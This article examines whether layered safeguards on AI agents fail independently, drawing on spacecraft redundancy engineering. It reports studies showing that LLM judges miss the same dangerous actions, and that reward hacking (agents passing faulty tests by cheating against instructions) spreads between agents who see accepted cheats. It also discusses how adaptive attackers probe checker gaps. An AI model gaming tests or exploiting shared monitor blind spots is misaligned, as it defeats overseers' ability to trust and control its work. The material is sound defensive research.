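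Ghanem suggests comparing two miss rates when one model builds software and another checks it. If the checker misses 30% of the builder's flaws but only 10% of flaws that researchers planted independently, the ratio of 3 is evidence that the two models share a blind spot. The comparison works only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the builder's own.

Another method scores each item by how many other models fail on it, then compares two models only on items with similar scores. This can overcorrect for difficulty. If ten models learned the same misconception from the same web pages, they would all fail on the same item, and the method would classify it as hard even though shared training caused the failures.

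The distinction matters mainly for choosing a repair. Replacing one of two safeguards with an unrelated model will help much more if the two share a blind spot than if the case is hard for every model.

### Rules and judges that check an agent's actions

An AI agent with access to tools can delete a database with a single command, so developers often put checks between the agent's decision and the action. The most direct evidence on safeguards comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026), which tested whether such checks miss the same actions.

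One check was a set of 174 fixed rules, each of which looks for a pattern in the text of the proposed action. The others were four language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and three of Anthropic's Claude models, called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. They examined 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. The rules missed 75 of the 560, Haiku and Opus 59 each, and Sonnet 95. If their misses were independent, each pair would miss the number of actions in the second column:

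| Pair of checks | Joint misses expected if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and Haiku | 8 | 9 |
| Rules and Opus | 8 | 7 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13 | 10 |
| Haiku and Opus | 6 | 29 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10 | 43 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10 | 49 |

The rules and the judges overlapped about as often as independent checks would, while pairs of judges missed the same actions four to five times too often. Yang also expresses this as the number of independent layers that would do as well:

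equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate of one layer)

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' own rates. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions, including 29 that both missed, so the two judges together were worth ln(29/560) / ln(59/560), or about 1.3 layers. A judge and the rules together were worth between 1.8 and 2.1 layers.

Using models from different companies helped little. Yang later tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on most of the actions. Its misses overlapped with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic judges about as much as the Anthropic judges' misses overlapped with one another. Models from different companies also shared many errors on the exam questions.

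Encouragingly, Yang found no link between the rules' misses and the judges', but too few actions got past both to rule one out. Even an independent check can be ineffective. On one of the three collections of actions, which covered subjects the rules were not written for, the rules missed 53% of the actions that should have been blocked.

The result was also weaker when Yang tested the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 pieces of risky code that another research team had collected. Every check missed more than half of them, and the misses of a judge and the rules were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

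Item difficulty affects this result too, accounting for between 32% and 62% of the excess overlap between judges, depending on how Yang measured difficulty. That range is too wide to tell how much of the overlap came from something the judges had in common.

These figures describe ordinary mistakes rather than attacks, because nobody was trying to defeat the checks. An earlier study, which Yang summarizes, included an attacker who adapted to the defences. It tested seven layers of protection around one model. Failures were correlated in all 15 pairs of layers it could measure, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75. Nearly all of these correlations disappeared after the researchers controlled for difficulty.

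GPT-5.5's results as a judge depended heavily on human review, which the study did not test. It referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human instead of approving or blocking them. It failed to stop 1.4% of the actions if a human would have stopped all 47, and 9.8% if nobody was there to review them. Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on which of these he assumed.

In the tests, Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the hosting service used the older Opus 4.8 for 50 of the 112 batches of actions. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was the model name recorded with each response. A company that used the two versions as separate checks might sometimes be running one version twice without knowing it.

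### Cheating that spread between agents

Yang's checks worked separately, but agents on a team often read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether misbehaviour spreads between such agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

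The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, so a correct program would fail. Their instructions were not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, which an automatic system labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Of the agents who saw a cheating program labelled "accepted", 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

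Several experiments changed one thing at a time, so they are good evidence that seeing the cheat caused the copying. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most, from 44% to 96%. For GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, the rate rose from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

This is closest to a propagating failure, because one agent's cheating made another's more likely. The other two routes also contributed. The faulty test was a common stress on every agent, and the large difference between models suggests that agents built on the same model shared a weakness. Even among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when one sentence in Vaid's instructions told them that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests.

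Most of the experiments concern the agents' own conduct, but one tested a safeguard. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agents read each program and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which makes it an excellent detector by the usual measure. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, although nearly all the cheats were labeled "rejected". The reviewer detected the cheating but did not keep it from spreading. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would do so.

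Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In teams where one member had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat. One warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Without warnings, the share of agents that cheated on one problem rose from 11% in the first round after that to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But every agent followed the rule on a second problem, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

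The habit also mostly faded when a fresh agent took over. Among agents who had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent had only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how often such an outbreak would start in normal use.

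### One outage, two chatbots

Unrelated models can also fail at the same time because they depend on the same supplier. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large part of the web, cut off many users of both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. Cloudflare traced the fault to a file used by its bot-detection software. A database change had doubled the file's size, making it too big for the software to handle. Spreading the software across many machines in different places didn't prevent the outage, because they all received the same file.

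A business that used one company's model to check the other's could have lost both at once, and comparing the models' answers beforehand would not have revealed the connection.

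## Can AI safeguards be separated as spacecraft systems are?

Developers can separate AI safeguards in many of the ways that engineers separate spacecraft parts, but each measure removes only some of what the safeguards share. Take again the company whose AI agent proposes payments to suppliers, with a filter, a second model and a human reviewer to catch fraud. Its main options are:

| Measure | Sharing it removes | What the safeguards may still share |
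|---|---|---|
| Checker from another developer | The base model | Public training data, training methods, distilled answers |
| Check without a language model | Everything the models learned | The data they read and the policy they enforce |
| Different inputs | Dependence on one document | Weaknesses of the model |
| Separate hosting | Data centre, power, some software | Network companies and every error of judgment |
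| Human review | Models and software | Hard cases, and the checker's opinion if the reviewer sees it first |
| Tests of all safeguards together | Nothing directly, but they can reveal sharing | Weaknesses that the tests did not trigger |

### Checkers from another developer

A quirk of the agent's model is somewhat less likely to defeat both the agent and its checker if the checker comes from another developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), pairs of AI judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. The average for pairs built on different models was 0.24, still well above zero.

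Even a moderate correlation limits what a large panel can add. A formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence as n correlated ones:

equivalent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a ρ of 0.39 for a panel of nine, which makes the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. As the number of judges, n, grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so a thousand judges with the same ρ would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item.

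In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) convert a similar result for nine judges from seven model families into β, the measure engineers use for common-cause failures. They get about 0.46, whereas the expected range for electronics of different designs is 0.005 to 0.05 under an engineering standard. The comparison is rough because the judges graded text rather than audited agents, and because 0.46 is the highest value that fits the data.

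Models from different developers resemble one another partly because developers train on much of the same public text, use similar methods and test against the same benchmarks. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors.

### Distillation and borrowed models

Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, creates a more direct link between models. A checker trained on answers from the agent's model may have learned some of that model's mistakes.

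Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

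Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. This dispute is about capability, so settling it would not show how many mistakes the models share. A model might inherit fewer of its teacher's errors if developers carefully checked the teacher's answers before training on them.

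Prominent American developers, in turn, build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). An American checker and a Chinese agent could therefore have the same base model under different brand names.

A buyer often can't find out whether two models share ancestry. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, so a developer that has used it that way has a reason not to say so. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. An auditor gets 0 if it has the same model, instructions and hosting as the system it audits, and 3 if the two have no learned component in common. On their principle that "unknown is not independent", the grade can't exceed 1 if either developer withholds its model's ancestry.

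### Checks that use no language model

A fixed rule, such as one that blocks payments to any bank account missing from the company's records, isn't trained, so it has no training data in common with the agent. In Yang's tests, such rules and AI judges missed the same dangerous actions about as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Yang also measured what an extra check adds to three AI judges, using each possible set of three from a pool of four. Across the four sets, adding the rules caught 86 actions that the three judges had failed to stop, while adding the remaining judge caught 22. These figures count a referral to a human as a failure to stop the action.

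Improving one check does not always improve the whole system. Adding rules for cloud computing cut the rule-based check's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but every set of three judges already stopped the actions that the new rules caught.

Rules still depend on the data that reaches them. If the software that fetches invoices cuts off long files, the agent and the rules both receive only the first part. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checked 3,413 web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of those, the file was exactly as long as the software's size limit.

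The rules can also contain the same misunderstanding of company policy as the agent's instructions, and they cover only what somebody thought to write down. Ghanem considers this limited coverage, not a lack of independence, the main weakness of such tools.

### The value of a weaker checker

Yang's figures show that it can be worth giving up some accuracy for independence. Claude Opus, which was as accurate as the Claude Haiku judge, also missed 49% of the dangerous actions that Haiku missed. The rules were less accurate overall but missed only 15% of those actions.

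A fully independent check could therefore miss 49% of all dangerous actions and still be as good a partner for Haiku as Opus, which missed about 11%. A check that missed more than 49% would be a worse partner than Opus. The rules missed 53% on subjects they were not written for, and most of their advantage disappeared. A judge with the rules did significantly better than two judges in all 12 comparisons on Yang's largest collection of actions, but in at most one of 12 on the unfamiliar subjects.

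Dung and Mai similarly argue that researchers should often prioritise a safety technique that fails in unusual conditions over a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

Separating the checks makes it less likely that they all miss a fraud, but more likely that at least one blocks an honest payment. Suppose that each of three checks wrongly blocks 5% of honest payments and that any one of them can stop a payment. If their false alarms always coincide, together they block 5% of honest payments. If the false alarms are independent, they block about 14% (1 − 0.95³).

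### Different inputs for the agent and the checker

Requiring agreement between sources of evidence, instead of counting votes, can reduce the false alarms. Zanolini tested a rule that approved a payment if the approving checkers had read at least two different sources. It blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule, and stopped fraud equally well. The twelve checkers in that test ran on language models from four families, and no approval rule could have withstood every attack on them. Adding one check that didn't use a language model solved this for the attacks Zanolini measured.

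Payments suit this approach because invoices, supplier records and bank details come from different places. A newly written program has no such independent record, but the checker can work from the customer's original request without seeing the first agent's code, explanation or tests. Otherwise, as *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out, it may adopt the first agent's misreading of the task, and the tests will then confirm the mistake. It is not yet known whether separate inputs are enough when both agents use the same model.

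Checking different records also can't help if the request itself is illegitimate. A payment ordered by someone who has taken over a manager's account may match every record.

### Separate hosting

Running the agent and its checker in different data centres protects against a local power cut or break-in, but not against errors of judgment. Buying the two from separate developers also does not guarantee separate hosts. For example, SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a rival AI developer, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

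On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down at about the same time. Walker (2026) called this unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologized to its "impacted compute partners", according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem and OpenAI a routing error. Nobody had publicly confirmed a common cause, so the outages are weak evidence of a shared host, but they show that a backup from another company may be unavailable when the first service fails.

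### Human review

A reviewer who repeats a check from the original records doesn't depend on the agent's model, tools or hosting. Some cases will still be hard for both the reviewer and the agent, and the reviewer may adopt the agent's view. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure programs but were more likely to believe their programs were secure. Other research found that even experts stop checking properly when an automated system is nearly always right.

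Ghanem therefore sets conditions for useful review. Reviewers should record their own judgment before they see the machine's, have enough time, and regularly practise the task unaided. Managers should also slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If a reviewer never overrules a system known to make mistakes, they are probably not checking its output.

Some evidence supports the first condition. In experiments, people relied less on a machine if they had to decide before seeing its answer. Ghanem proposes to test the hypothesis that this also reduces joint failures.

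More human review isn't always better. A person who has to approve thousands of routine payments starts approving them out of habit. Ghanem expects checking a sample to catch more errors in such cases, and would reserve individual approval mainly for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo.

### Measuring independence

Ghanem's main proposal is to measure a checker's independence instead of inferring it from company names. The measure is the checker's miss rate for the agent's own mistakes divided by its miss rate for planted ones. A ratio of 1 indicates independence.

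*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends that testers calculate a separate ratio for each type of mistake, because two models may fail independently on one type and together on another. Testers should repeat the measurement whenever either model changes, and keep the test cases secret so that nobody can prepare for them. The person accountable for the system decides what ratio is acceptable.

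Ghanem says it would count against the proposal if the developers' names alone explained most of the differences in the ratio, because there would then be little need to measure how far the models' data and ancestry overlap. The article is conceptual and reports no new experiment, so nobody yet knows how well the full procedure works.

Ratios for pairs of safeguards can't give the failure rate of a whole set, so Yang recommends choosing checks that work in different ways and then testing them together. Better sets are harder to test because their safeguards all fail together less often. Yang's rules and four judges all missed the same action only twice in 560 cases, so the true rate of joint misses could plausibly be from about 0.04% to 1.3%.

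### The case for borrowing from spacecraft engineering

The same calculations for joint failure apply to thrusters and software, as does the basic advice to find out what the units share before adding another. AI developers can follow some of this advice more easily than spacecraft engineers. An extra checker adds no mass, though it adds cost, delay and false alarms. Developers can replace a faulty checker within hours, whereas Starliner's redesigned valves may not fly until 2028.

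Software is also much cheaper to test than a spacecraft. About 30,000 realistic trials without a joint failure would show, with 95% confidence, that a set of safeguards fails together less than once in 10,000 cases. Running that many trials is impractical for a spacecraft but feasible for automated checks.

The hard part is making the trials realistic and knowing the right answers. When a person independently relabelled 224 of the cases in Yang's study, 31 labels differed from the originals, and the researchers discarded those cases. Running 30,000 variations on one kind of fraud would also reveal little about other kinds. The trials can't easily include a human reviewer, who would get tired or notice the test.

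### The case against, and some replies

The most serious objection is that, unlike heat, a fraudster searches for gaps. An AI agent might too, if its training has rewarded it for getting round obstacles. Suppose a filter and a checker each let through 1% of fraudulent emails, independently of each other. A single email has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both, but a fraudster who sends 10,000 different emails has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Yang warns against treating the results as protection from an attacker who adapts, since someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

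Separation still helps. If the filter and checker had exactly the same weaknesses, the fraudster would need only about 100 emails for the same chance. The extra attempts also give the company more time to notice the attack and block the sender. Against a determined attacker, though, counting the different things they would have to defeat is more useful than multiplying failure rates. Designers of NASA's fault containment regions similarly ask what one fault can affect, however unlikely that fault is.

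Another objection is that AI failure rates are too unstable for methods that rely on long records of similar parts. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Results for the same version also varied with test conditions. An earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless ones, while the later run raised 76 false alarms.

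This is a good reason not to borrow β values from pumps or electronics, or to rely on last year's figure for an AI checker. But the pattern of joint failure varied less than the individual failure rates. In all three of Yang's main rounds of testing, two judges were equivalent to no more than about 1.5 independent layers, while a judge combined with the rules was equivalent to at least 1.8, again with referrals counted as misses. So a developer could reasonably use this pattern to choose checks, then measure the failure rates again after each change.

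Critics could also say that a thruster has a clear job, while people disagree about what an AI system should refuse to do. Ghanem notes that an automated check can only compare an action with a stated requirement. The people the system serves have to decide whether that requirement is right, however many independent checkers are added.

Spacecraft have had faulty requirements too. Beech ordered Apollo 13's heater switches for the wrong voltage, but engineers could have found the right voltage by checking the launch equipment. No measurement can settle whether an AI model should answer a question about a dangerous chemical, so even safeguards that fail independently may all enforce a rule that many people think is wrong.
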